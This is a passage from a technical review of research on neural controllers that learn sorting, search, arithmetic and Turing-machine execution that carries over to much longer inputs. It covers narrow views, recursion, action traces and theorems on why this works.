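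A view can also be too narrow. The 20 comparisons can be the same before and after quick sort divides the list around the pivot, even though the correct next instruction differs. Li and colleagues therefore added the previous instruction to the view, which made it 129 numbers long. There were now 2,096 possible instructions. With this interface, a controller learned to imitate quick sort perfectly at every length they tested.

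### Fewer steps than the teacher

A controller that only imitates can at best match its teacher, so Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The controller tries out its own instructions, and training makes the ones that lead to higher reward more likely. Each step carried a fixed penalty, so finishing sooner gave a higher total reward.

Long runs and thousands of possible instructions make it hard to find a good program by trial and error. For every state the controller reached, training therefore also computed the instruction the teacher would choose there and added −0.001 · log p(teacher's instruction | s) to the loss. This term guides the controller, but its weight is small enough to let the controller depart from the teacher when another instruction saves steps.

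Li and colleagues trained controllers on lists of 10 to 20 elements when the teacher was insertion sort, and 30 to 50 when it was quick sort, which is slower than insertion sort on very short lists. They selected the best controllers by their results at the training lengths. The table shows the average number of steps each program took, and every program sorted all its test lists.

| Program | 50 elements | 1,000 elements | 100,000 elements |
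|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 1,276 | 501,052 | did not finish |
| Learned, insertion sort as teacher | 1,229 | 500,057 | did not finish |
| Quick sort | 789 | 27,634 | 4,602,545 |
| Learned, quick sort as teacher | 728 | 25,635 | 4,227,102 |
| Learned without a teacher, quick sort interface | 1,316 | 502,036 | did not finish |

The controller that learned from insertion sort saves about one step per element, which is almost 4% of the steps at 50 elements but only 0.2% at 1,000. The controller that learned from quick sort saves 7% to 8% at all three lengths, so its improvement carried over to lists 2,000 times as long as the longest in training.

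Without a teacher, the controller needed an extra reward for swaps that increased the number of neighbouring pairs in the right order. It learned to sort correctly, but it never found a method as fast as quick sort, even though its interface allowed one. At 1,000 elements it took about 20 times as many steps as the controller with a teacher.

The tests at 100,000 elements covered 100 lists. They cannot rule out a 3% failure rate, because a program that fails on 3% of random lists still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests. The lists were also random orderings without repeated values, so the controllers never trained on two different elements that compare as equal. Li and colleagues could not prove that the controllers trained with reinforcement learning are correct, because their behaviour no longer matches a known algorithm.

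### Right answers that take too long

Li and colleagues used nearly the same view for finding a number in an ordered list. The controller also sees how the target compares with the element at each index variable. It can set a variable to the midpoint between two others, or report that the target is found or missing. This is enough for binary search, which repeatedly checks the middle element and discards the half that cannot contain the target. Doubling the length of the list adds only about one more halving.

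Again, every program gave the right answer in every test, but the average number of steps varied widely.

| List length | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 6.3 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 19.1 | 21.8 |
| Learned, binary search as teacher | 4.1 | 7.0 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 85.8 |
| Learned without a teacher | 4.3 | 9.9 | 29.7 | 85.7 | 168.6 |
| Checking elements in order | 9.7 | 23.3 | 106.7 | 220.7 | 446.6 |

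On short lists, the learned programs beat or roughly match binary search. Near the training lengths, their step counts grow roughly with the logarithm of the list length, as in binary search. At much greater lengths, they grow linearly. Going from 500 to 1,000 elements doubles the steps of both learned programs but adds fewer than three steps to binary search. A program that halved the range a few times and then moved to the target one place at a time would behave like this.

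The controller can therefore stay correct on longer lists but become less efficient, which a test that counts only right answers would not detect. To report a number as found, the controller only has to check that the target equals the element at one of its variables, and this check is the same at every length. The quickest way to reach that element depends on the length, and training rewarded speed only on short lists.

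The third problem was 0/1 knapsack, which involves choosing items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Finding the best selection can take exponential time, so Li and colleagues compared programs by the total value they reached within a fixed number of steps. The baseline, depth-first search, works through all possible selections in a fixed order. The controller trained without a teacher on 4 to 8 items. On 640 items, it reached a total value of 164.56 in 20 steps per item, slightly more than the 164.22 that depth-first search reached in 100 steps per item.

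Both results are poor for a problem of this size. The weights and values were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the limit was half the total weight. Adding items in the order given until the knapsack is full yields a value of about 160. Taking items with the most value per unit of weight first would yield about 260. The interface that let the program run on 640 items also kept the controller from following this second rule, because it provides only yes-or-no facts, such as whether another item would fit, and no direct measure of an item's value per unit of weight.

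### Recursion keeps each call short

A narrow view of the data isn't enough if the network can still pick up the length of the input through its memory. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) describes a controller, the NPI, that sees only the entries under its pointers, the name of the current program and that program's arguments. It then either calls a subprogram or returns to the caller. Its core is an LSTM, so its choices also depend on a hidden state that persists while a program runs.

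Reed and de Freitas trained the NPI on 1,216 traces of bubble sort, with lists of 2 to 20 single-digit numbers. It sorted lists of up to about 60 elements. On longer lists, its pointers moved the wrong number of steps during a sweep, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of trouble with counting. In this version of bubble sort, one program performs a whole sweep by calling a compare-and-swap subprogram once for each pair of neighbours. The network carries its hidden state through the entire sweep, which on a long list involves far more calls than in training.

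Addition generalized to longer inputs much better. According to the revised version of *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015), a network trained on sums of up to 20 digits added correctly at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits. A plain LSTM also reached just over 2,000 digits when it received the two digits of each column together, lowest column first, and wrote each digit of the answer immediately. When it had to read both numbers before answering, it barely got past five digits. Lining up the digits gave the LSTM much of the advantage that the NPI gets from its pointers.

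Cai and colleagues kept the NPI and changed only its traces. In the original traces for addition, the main program loops through the columns. In the new traces, it handles one column and then calls itself to add the rest. Every call starts with the hidden state at zero, so the network has no memory of earlier columns. The scratchpad holds what it needs from them, such as the carry. Each call takes a fixed number of steps however long the numbers are, so there are few enough different situations that Cai and colleagues could check them all and prove the programs correct.

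| Task | Training traces | Largest training input | Largest test input | Extrapolation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 1,670 |
| Bubble sort | 100 | 2 elements | 90 elements | 45 |
| Topological sort | 6 | 7 nodes | 120 nodes | 17 |
| Quick sort | 4 | 5 elements | 70 elements | 14 |

The recursive programs made no mistakes on any of the four tasks. The non-recursive versions, trained on the same problems, matched them on addition and on topological sort, which orders the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forward. They did worse on bubble sort and quick sort. In bubble sort, the non-recursive program sorted all lists of two elements, 6.7% of lists of three and none of eight. In quick sort, its accuracy fell from 100% at 7 elements to 20% at 22 and 0% at 70.

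Partial recursion did not help much. Cai and colleagues trained a bubble sort program that called itself after each sweep but still used ordinary loops within the sweep. It sorted 23% of lists of three elements and none of the lists of eight. Every loop whose length depended on the input had to become recursive.

In another experiment, the network saw only which of two elements was larger, not the digits themselves, and was trained on three lists of six or seven elements. The non-recursive program sorted 86.7% of lists of seven, 6.7% of lists of eight and none of nine. The recursive program sorted every list up to 70. Both programs had the same narrow view of the data, and the difference came from resetting the hidden state. Li and colleagues go further and give the controller no hidden state.

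Recent language models use the same idea. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes models that hand a subtask to a fresh copy of themselves, which starts with an empty context and returns only its result. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared such a model with one that sees all the earlier text. Both learned from the same traces with the same correct next symbols and differed only in the text they could see, so this comparison isolates the effect of restricting what the model sees better than the sorting experiment does.

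For example, to compute add(square(double(2)), 1), the recursive model works out square(4) without seeing the rest of the expression. Once it had enough data, the model with the full view matched the recursive model on test problems like those in training. But its accuracy collapsed on traces only modestly longer than the training traces, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones.

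The model with the full view could have learned the right rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer can find the relevant part of the full text and apply the recursive rule to it, with only a few extra layers and a constant factor more weights. But training that favors simple rules will produce a shortcut if the shortcut is simpler and also fits the training data. For instance, the result of an inner step may equal the final answer in the training examples, so the model can learn to copy it. The recursive model cannot use cues outside the current subproblem, because its input doesn't include them.

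### How much of the algorithm is in the interface?

One objection is that the interface's designer has already done the hard part. Sorting by comparing neighbours is most of bubble sort, and an instruction that finds a midpoint is most of binary search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their interfaces are "heavily inspired by the known algorithms" and that a user has to design one for each task.

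A NeurIPS reviewer raised a related objection to *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), which trained transformers to carry out subroutines such as finding the smallest number, and to hide parts of the input at each step. The reviewer argued that this training requires already having the algorithm, and that a model that mimics a correct algorithm will trivially generalise. The first point is fair, but correct demonstrations alone don't guarantee that a network will generalise. The full-view controller learned from a correct algorithm and failed at 40 elements, and Cai and colleagues' non-recursive bubble sort learned from one and failed at three.

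Li and colleagues reply that the interface still leaves an enormous number of possible programs. They count 9⁶ · 16⁴ ≈ 3.48 × 10¹⁰ possible views. A program assigns one of 28 instructions to each view, so there are 28^(3.48 × 10¹⁰) programs. Some sort correctly, and a few of those are faster than insertion sort, but nearly all programs fail.

This count is too high because it includes impossible views, such as v₁ being left of v₂, v₂ left of v₃ and v₃ left of v₁. For lists without repeated values, fewer than 400,000 views are possible. That still leaves far too many programs to try one by one, but their number is a poor measure of how hard it is to learn a good one, because the bubble sort program uses only two of the 20 comparisons and a teacher gives the right instruction at every step.

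The controllers trained without a teacher are better evidence that learning contributes to the result. With the simpler interface, one of them learned a method that sorted 1,000 elements in 748,785 steps, about as many as bubble sort takes. But no controller learned a method like quick sort without a teacher demonstrating quick sort. In these experiments, the interface made correct sorting learnable, the teacher supplied the fast method, and reinforcement learning made that method 7% to 8% faster.

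Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, measured how much such help matters. They trained an NPI by reinforcement learning without traces. The designer instead supplied a list of subprograms, a ranking that determined which could call which, and a test of whether each had done its job. The recursive version, trained on lists of up to four elements, sorted all 40 test lists of 100 elements when a tree search tried out possible continuations before each step, but 10% of them without the search. A non-recursive version trained without the subprograms, also on lists of up to four elements, sorted 42% of lists of four and 1% of lists of six, even with the search.

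Papazov and colleagues make a similar objection to recursive traces. The calls and returns show the network how the algorithm divides into parts, which someone watching the algorithm run would not see. Their own traces leave out this information.

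## Can a network learn a whole procedure by watching its actions?

Some traces record an expert's actions but leave out its internal state. Papazov and Flammarion compare this to a student watching a teacher add two numbers on a blackboard. The student can see which digit the teacher looks at, what the teacher writes and where the chalk goes next, but not the carry in the teacher's head. Papazov and colleagues trained small networks on such traces. In their best-known case, binary addition, a network with 891 weights learned from 25 sums of up to three digits and made no mistakes in tests at 5,000 digits.

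The blackboard, an external store that grows as needed, matters as much as the traces. It can hold numbers of any length, so the controller only has to keep track of its current step. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works this way. It follows a finite table of rules to read and write one symbol at a time on an endless tape. A controller that can represent any finite table of rules can therefore carry out any algorithm, provided the store is large enough.

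### Early controllers with tapes and grids

*Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) connected a controller to a tape or grid holding the input and to a second tape for the output. The controller could move around the input but not write on it. *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) added a memory tape.

In one set of experiments, Zaremba and colleagues supplied the correct movements during training, so the controller only had to learn which symbols to write. One task was to reverse a string by moving right to an end marker, then moving left and copying each symbol. A feed-forward controller, which has no memory of earlier steps, did this without error in test runs of up to 20,000 steps, but LSTM controllers did not. An LSTM trained on strings of up to 10 symbols had also learned the length of those strings.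 Once it moved further than that, its predictions of which way to move became uncertain, because the end marker had always appeared by then in training.

Removing the memory is no general remedy, since the feed-forward controller failed completely at addition, which needs a carry.

In other experiments, the controller had to find the movements by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct output digit. In all ten runs, it learned to add two numbers written in adjacent rows with their digits aligned, and it still succeeded at 1,000 digits. It could also multiply a long number by a single digit at 100 digits in all ten runs, but at 1,000 digits in none. Controllers that had received the correct movements failed in much the same way on long inputs, so Zaremba and colleagues attributed the failures to the controller's inexact memory rather than to the search for the right actions.

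### A controller on a grid

In the version by Papazov and colleagues, the memory is an unlimited two-dimensional grid, and the controller can write to any cell. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there (often the same one), and then either moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stops. A hand-written expert program supplies the training traces.

The main controller is a *differentiable finite-state transducer*, or DFST. An ordinary finite-state transducer has a fixed list of states and a table that gives, for each state and each symbol it reads, an output and a next state. A DFST replaces the state with a list h of d numbers. For each symbol x, it has three learned matrices, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. When it reads the symbol x_t at step t, it computes:

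h_t = A[x_t] · h_{t−1}

write scores: ŝ_t = B[x_t] · h_{t−1}

move scores: m̂_t = C[x_t] · h_{t−1}

It then writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move.

Any ordinary transducer with d states fits this form exactly. Let state i be a list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Column i of A[x] then needs a single 1, in the row of the next state, and B[x] and C[x] encode the outputs in the same way. Training instead starts with each A[x] set to the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. B and C start at zero, and h₀ starts as a list of ones.

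The training loss over a trace of T steps compares the scores with the expert's actions:

loss = (1/2T) · Σ ( ‖ŝ_t − s_t‖² + ‖m̂_t − m_t‖² )

Here s_t and m_t are lists with a 1 for the expert's choice and zeros elsewhere. Training uses *teacher forcing*, where the controller receives the expert's readings at every step, whatever it would have done itself. The update contains only matrix products, which can be grouped in any way, so a computer can process the steps of a trace in parallel.

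### Remembering a digit across blank cells

The sum 1 + 1 in binary shows what the controller has to work out for itself. The three symbols lie side by side on the grid. The expert uses the first number as a running total. It takes the last digit of the second number, erases it, travels to the matching column of the total and adds it there. A plus sign in the row below marks that column. The expert spends its first eight steps placing this marker and finding the last digit. It then continues as follows:

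| Step | Reads | Writes | Moves | Internal state (not in the trace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | blank | down | picking up a digit |
| 10 | blank | blank | left | holding a 1 |
| 11 | blank | blank | left | holding a 1 |
| 12 | + | + | up | holding a 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | left | holding a 1 |
| 14 | blank | 1 | down | passing on a carry |

The total is now 10, which is two in binary. Another twelve steps move the marker, find no digits left to add, and clear the plus signs.

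If the second number had been 0, steps 10 to 12 would look the same, but at step 13 the expert would write 1 and move down. The controller can predict that step only if its state differs between the two cases from step 9 onwards and remains different across every blank cell on the way. The distance is four cells in a sum of two three-digit numbers. With 5,000 digits, it is 5,001 cells, and the controller makes the trip 5,000 times.

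### Tests at 5,000 and 1,000 digits

Each training set contains every pair of single-digit numbers and a random selection of longer pairs. The table shows the best runs.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Numbers in h | Weights | Length passed | Training settings that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 11 | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 19 | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
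| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 32 | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 108 | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

The extrapolation ratios are about 1,670 for addition and 200 for multiplication. Papazov and colleagues capped the tests at 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, and the best controllers had not failed by then. An earlier version of the work, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), stopped at between 180 and 3,850 digits, depending on the task, because longer runs did not fit into their GPU's memory. The newer tests process a run in pieces.

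A controller passed a length if every action matched the expert's on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 999…9 plus 111…1. All nine binary addition runs passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed the repeated-digit tests.

The tests also used teacher forcing. This is a fair way to test for perfection, because if every action matches, the controller would have produced the same grid and readings on its own. The one reservation is that the parallel computation and a step-by-step run can round slightly differently.

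The nine settings for each task differed in training length and in how gradually the learning rate rose at the start. Longer training did not reliably help. In one binary addition run, the controller handled repeated digits up to a length of 2,630 after 200,000 updates, only 1,062 after 300,000, and the full 5,000 after 400,000. The expert for binary addition has 11 states, but h did not need to be that large. Controllers with 8, 11, 14 and 17 numbers in h all reached 5,000 digits, while one with 5 did not.

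Papazov and colleagues also tried a variant whose matrix columns are each a list of probabilities, which makes the learned states easier to read. This variant reached the limits on both binary tasks in five of nine settings. On the decimal tasks, it could not fit even very small training sets, because the probabilities moved to 0 or 1 too early and training stalled.

Ordinary recurrent networks can replace the DFST, so the result does not depend on the DFST's particular update. A simple recurrent network with 1,513 weights and a GRU with 3,977 both reached 5,000 digits in binary addition after training on 25 traces. With 5,129 and 14,089 weights respectively, they reached 1,000 digits in binary multiplication after training on 100 traces. These were single runs with settings chosen for each network, so they do not show which design is more reliable.

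The DFST's success is somewhat surprising because its update only multiplies the state. If reading a blank cell preserves both "holding a 1" and "holding a 0", it also preserves any mixture of the two, so a controller that drifts from one towards the other will not recover while it crosses blank cells. But after it delivers the digit, both states lead to "returning to the marker", so a mixture of them does too. If the learned matrices work roughly like the expert's table, this kind of drift can last only until the controller delivers the digit.

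### A controller that reads its program from the grid

In the arithmetic tasks, the weights contain the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues also trained a *universal* controller, which reads an algorithm from the grid and executes it. The algorithm is written as the rule table of a Turing machine, with the input below it. Each row of the table lists a symbol, a current state, the next state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. For each simulated step, the controller reads the current input symbol, searches for the matching row, and writes and moves as the row specifies. Three bookmark symbols mark its positions in the table and on the input, and it can jump directly to any of them.

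A DFST with 4,335 weights learned to run programs from 75 traces of five programs on inputs of at most five symbols. One program computes parity, two shift a string by one cell, and two step through a chain of states while rewriting bits. The DFST then ran these programs on inputs of 500 symbols. It also ran five programs that were not in its training data, which flip every bit, compute a running parity, delete certain bits, reverse a string and copy a string.

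Running a new program requires less generalization than it may seem to, because the controller looks up a row the same way in every table. Larger tables are a harder test. One of the chain programs had 21 states in training and 2,001 in the longest test, so its state codes grew from three symbols to seven, and the controller had to compare codes longer than any in its training.

With half as much training, the controller reached 500 symbols on only eight or nine of the ten programs, depending on the number of traces. The failures were on reversing, copying and the second chain program. Two of the nine settings for the variant with probabilities succeeded on all ten programs. Several others handled all eight programs of fixed size but failed when the table grew.

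### What action traces can identify

Papazov and Flammarion prove that learning from action traces avoids the limit that Gold's theorem places on learning from answers alone. Their learner goes through finite controllers in order of size, starting with the smallest, and always guesses the first one that reproduces every trace so far.

This works because the learner can always finish checking a candidate. A candidate must respond to each recorded reading with an action, so the check ends when the trace ends. If the learner saw only answers, a candidate program may run forever, and the learner could not tell whether it was just slow. Only finitely many candidates come before the expert on the list, and each either behaves like the expert on every input or eventually gets a trace wrong. The learner therefore settles on a controller that computes the right function.

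In practice, the search would never finish. The binary addition expert has ten working states and four symbols, so its table has 40 entries. Each entry has 164 possible values: 160 specify a symbol to write, a direction and a next state, and the other four write a symbol and stop. There are therefore about 4 × 10^88 possible tables of this size. Papazov and colleagues instead use gradient descent, which is fast but lacks the theorem's guarantee.

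A second theorem limits learners even when they have unlimited computing time. Papazov and Flammarion ask how many traces a learner needs before its guess is right and stays right, whatever further traces follow. They prove that no learner can keep the total length of these traces below any bound that a program could compute from the expert's size. For example, an expert might simulate another program for as many steps as its input has symbols, and behave differently only if that program finishes. To see the difference, a learner needs an input long enough for the program to finish. By Turing's halting theorem, no general method can determine how long that is, or whether such an input exists.

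An ordinary finite-state transducer is much easier to learn than a controller that moves on a grid. A teacher can feed the transducer any string, and Gold proved in 1978 that a modest amount of well-chosen data is enough to identify it. A grid controller reads only the cells it moves to, so some of its rules may go unobserved for a very long time.

The second theorem is about the worst case, but the arithmetic experts are much easier to learn from because short sums use their rules. Even so, Papazov and colleagues warn that a random training set can miss a rule. The choice of expert also matters. Papazov and Flammarion show that every function computable on all inputs has some expert, possibly using extra symbols, that a fast method can learn from with only a modest number of traces.

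### Traces that write the state down

*To Infinity and Beyond*, a paper from Apple, combines fixed-memory models with external tools. It begins with a theorem about what these models cannot do without tools. If a model's memory has S possible states and the model must read the whole problem before answering, its answer depends only on its state at that moment. It therefore has at most S best guesses, one for each state. The number of possible sums grows about tenfold with each extra digit, so beyond some length, most correct answers are not among those guesses.

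The theorem covers any task for which the number of likely answers grows without limit as the problem gets larger. This number is the size of the smallest set of answers that together have probability α. Beyond some problem size, the model is wrong with probability at least 1 − α. For addition, this holds for every α above zero, so the error rate approaches 100%. Writing out its reasoning first does not help the model, because the reasoning goes through the same limited memory. A single tool call does not help either. The theorem does not apply to a network that writes each digit as soon as it has read the two digits above it.

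The second theorem concerns models that can call a tool any number of times. The tool in the proof is a memory with a pointer that can read, write and move left or right. For every task that a Turing machine can perform, there are training traces from which a simple learner can reach any error rate above zero and stay within it at all larger input sizes. The traces follow the Turing machine step by step and record its current state in words that the model generates, called thoughts. The learner stores the response to each combination of state and symbol it sees, and looks it up when the combination occurs again. There are finitely many combinations, so enough training data will contain all but the very rare ones.

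The Apple team's experiments used standard networks trained by gradient descent, including a Mamba model with about 130 million weights. In the addition traces, two pointers move along the two numbers, and the model writes each digit of the sum and the carry in its chain of thought, which it can reread later. After training on numbers of up to 5 digits, Mamba and an LSTM got every 1,000-digit test right. A transformer with the same training failed on longer numbers. When Mamba had a calculator that took the whole sum in one call, it was perfect at 5 digits but hardly worked on longer numbers. It did poorly even at 5 digits when it had to predict the memory's contents instead of reading them.

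The table shows four other tasks. Each entry is the largest problem on which a model scored above 5%, with its score there.

| Model | Long number × 1 digit (trained to 10 digits) | Long number × 2 digits (trained to 10 digits) | Logic graph (trained to 10 nodes) | Tower of Hanoi (trained to 8 disks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (98%) | 12 (49%) |
| LSTM | 500 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
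| GRU | 500 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| Pythia (transformer) | 20 (79%) | 14 (12%) | 1,000 (5%) | 8 (100%) |
| Mistral-style transformer | 13 (25%) | 20 (33%) | 500 (9%) | 8 (100%) |

In the logic-graph task, each node combines one or two earlier values with "and", "or" and "not", and the model uses a search tool to find the values it needs. When multiplying by one digit, the LSTM and GRU both dropped suddenly from 100% accuracy at 500 digits to 5% or less at 1,000 digits.

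The Mistral-style transformer also has a fixed memory, because it can look back only 512 symbols. Its poor results suggest that fixed memory and a good tool are not enough, and that how a model updates its memory matters too. The comparison favours every model somewhat, because the team searched over training settings and reported the best of two seeds, or of up to ten for the Tower of Hanoi.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one rod to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so going from 8 disks to 12 multiplies the number of disks by only 1.5 but raises the number of moves from 255 to 4,095. The model writes out the position after every move, which takes more than 385,000 symbols for 12 disks, and one wrong symbol makes the whole solution count as a failure. All ten Mamba seeds got at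 least 99.75% of the symbols right at 12 disks, but the share of fully correct solutions varied widely, and the best seed reached 49%. If errors were independent, that seed's error rate would be about one in 540,000 symbols.

The team also tested a task closer to everyday programming. In a collection of small Python files, a function needed a variable that the main program had not passed on, and the model had to pass it through every function in between. The team fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights each, using about 100,000 traces for each method of generating them and collections of up to 16 files. Pythia did better on small collections, solving over 90% when trained on traces from an existing coding agent. Mamba did better on collections larger than those in training, but only when trained on traces that showed repeated runs of the program and edits to a few files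 at a time. When the traces showed all the files being printed and then all the changes being made at once, Mamba failed on large collections, as expected from the first theorem.

### Do the traces give the algorithm away?

An action trace shows every step of the method, so there may be little left to learn. Papazov and colleagues themselves raised this objection in 2025 to work by Hou and colleagues, who trained a transformer on the steps of a Turing machine. They argued that because the traces included the machine's state, the transformer only had to memorise the algorithm. The Apple traces are open to the same objection because they include the carry, and the learner in the second theorem only memorises.

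When the traces omit the state, the addition controller has to learn that it must remember a digit, when to pick it up and when it can forget it. A network that produces the correct actions also may not have learned the right rule. For example, the LSTMs learned the length of their training strings.

But the expert's design keeps the hidden part small. The expert marks the current column on the grid, stores the running total there and works through each carry immediately, so it only has to remember what it is doing and at most one digit. A person had to devise this method. The trace also records exactly which cell the expert reads, while a student watching a teacher at a blackboard can only judge this from the teacher's gaze.

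The network also copies the expert's inefficiency, including moving across the second number for every digit. Traces may not be necessary for addition. Zaremba and colleagues' controllers learned to add 1,000-digit numbers from rewards for correct digits, although the columns were already aligned at the start. Traces make a clearer difference in decimal multiplication. The Neural GPUs that Price and colleagues trained on answers alone multiplied random 100-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy but failed on some very simple products, while the best trace-trained controllers passed every random and repeated-digit test at 1,000 digits.

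## Which algorithms carry over to every length, and why?

Papazov and colleagues' adding controllers and Li and colleagues' sorting controllers both choose each action from very little information. An adding controller reads one symbol and has to remember at most one digit, while a sorting controller receives the results of 20 comparisons. A longer input requires more decisions of the same kinds. If short inputs already require every kind of decision, a rule that makes each kind correctly works at any length. Yuhang He and Si Wu state this idea as a theorem in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* and test it on fifteen tasks.

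### Coordinates and coincidences

He and Wu define a learner's *situation* as everything its next action depends on: the current symbol, its internal state and whatever it retrieves from memory. A quantity in the situation is a *coordinate* if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer. Positions, counts, elapsed time and hidden values that drift with input length are all coordinates. A *coincidence* is whether two things agree, such as two symbols or two readings of a counter, so its value is yes or no at every input size.

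Suppose a learner reads a coordinate when it answers and is right on every input up to size N, but the coordinate takes a new value on some longer input. A second learner that differs only in its answer for that value would match the first on every input up to size N and disagree with it on the longer one, so no training example up to size N can show which is right. He and Wu compare this to "quus", an operation that the philosopher Saul Kripke invented, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. A child who has only added numbers below 57 has no evidence against quus.

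This cannot go on forever if the learner reads only the current symbol, one of finitely many internal states, and records of finitely many kinds that it finds by checking for coincidences. Such a learner can meet only a finite number of situations, S, so with A possible actions there are at most A^S rules. Each wrong rule has a shortest input on which it fails. Let N_teach be the length of the longest of these inputs. Any learner of this kind that is right on all inputs up to length N_teach is right on every input its memory can handle.

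Programs lose no computing power by giving up coordinates. A Turing machine can run any algorithm, yet its rules refer only to the current state and the symbol under the head, not to the head's position on the tape.

### Reversing a string and adding two numbers

One way to reverse a string is to store each symbol under its position number and then look up the numbers in reverse order. If a network is trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, position number 41 never occurs in training.

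Another way uses a counter whose reading the controller cannot see. The controller moves the counter up by one for each symbol it reads, and the memory files the symbol under the counter's current reading. To answer, the controller retrieves the symbol most recently filed under the current reading, outputs it and moves the counter down by one. Reversing 110 takes six steps:

| Step | Counter (hidden from the controller) | Reads | Retrieves | Outputs |
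|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | 3 | end of input | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | end of input | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | end of input | 1 | 1 |

The controller's situation is defined by whether it is reading or answering, which symbol it reads and which symbol it retrieves. He and Wu count eight situations, all of which occur in strings of one or two symbols. Reversing 500 symbols takes 1,000 steps but involves the same eight situations.

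Binary addition has more situations, 67 in all. He and Wu wrote a controller by hand that adds two numbers written one after the other, lowest bit first. It uses three counters to find the matching bits and to tell when no ones are left, which is when the sum can end. Each situation is a combination of conditions such as the two current bits, the carry and whether any ones remain. The last new situation appears in inputs of nine symbols, such as two four-bit numbers with a plus sign. They found these figures by running the controller on 200 random inputs of each length up to 60, so they could have missed a very rare situation.

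A learner that acts like this controller on all inputs of up to nine symbols must also act like it on longer ones, because the learner never reaches a situation it hasn't already handled. But it has to match the controller's every move, stored record and change of state, as well as its answers. Traces of all these would be enough evidence of a match, but answers alone are not, because a learner can get short sums right by another method, in which case only the guarantee based on N_teach applies.

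### Fifteen tasks and a million symbols

In their experiments, He and Wu designed the memory by hand and trained only the controller, a gated recurrent unit with 256 numbers in its state. The memory has three counters and stores one record per step. At each step, the controller can move a counter by up to two places or reset it to zero, and 36 built-in lookups return earlier records with matching counter readings. The controller receives these records and the current symbol, but never the counter readings.

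Each counter consists of five rings that turn together and have 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions. No two of these numbers share a factor, so the rings are all back at their starting positions only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 moves. The counter therefore has 2,310 different readings, and counts that differ by a multiple of 2,310 get the same reading.

Training used only problems and their answers, with inputs of 1 to 40 symbols. A run that got less than 99% right at lengths 31 to 40 could restart up to five times. The tests covered every length from 41 to 500, and a run passed if its average score was at least 99%. The score counts correct symbols rather than whole answers, so it is more lenient than exact match. The input contained a placeholder for each symbol of the answer, so the controller did not have to decide when to stop.

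Of 45 runs (three per task), 30 fit the training lengths, and 27 of those also passed on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. The table shows results for eleven of the tasks.

| Task | Situations in the hand-written controller | Length by which all have occurred | Result at 41 to 500 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 6 | 2 | passed |
| Reverse a string | 8 | 2 | passed |
| Track a position on a cycle of five | 20 | 3 | two of three runs passed |
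| Write a string twice | 22 | 3 | passed |
| Push and pop a stack, then list it | 25 | 4 | passed |
| List the odd positions, then the even ones | 22 | 5 | passed |
| Add two binary numbers | 67 | 9 | passed |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 without brackets | 505 | 15 | passed |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | 221 | 6 | no run fit the training lengths |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets | 378 | 29 | no run fit the training lengths |
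| Solve an equation modulo 5 | 1,003 | 49 | no run fit the training lengths |

He and Wu trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data. Of the 19 LSTM runs that fit the training lengths, 12 also passed at longer lengths, all on tasks that need only a finite number of states. None of the 19 transformer runs that fit the training lengths passed. On reversal, the transformer made no errors at 40 symbols but fell to chance by length 50. He and Wu attribute this to its position coordinates, since positions beyond 40 never occurred in training.

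No run fit multiplication or square roots either. He and Wu had predicted three of the five failures. Sorting five kinds of symbol in this format takes four counters, one for each boundary between kinds, but the memory had only three. In a separate experiment with three, four and five kinds, networks with enough counters learned to sort exactly at every tested length, while no network with too few fit its training data. For multiplication and square roots, nobody knows a procedure that produces a digit of the answer at every step with a limited number of lookups.

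The two failures on brackets and equations have a different cause. A hand-written controller with one counter can do either task, but training never produced one. In the equation task, some situations first occur at 49 symbols, so even a perfect fit on inputs of up to 40 symbols would not have covered them all.

The successful networks learned the intended procedures. In every reversal network, a counter went up by one for each input symbol and down by one for each output symbol. In every network that learned to write a string twice, a counter returned to zero and counted up again.

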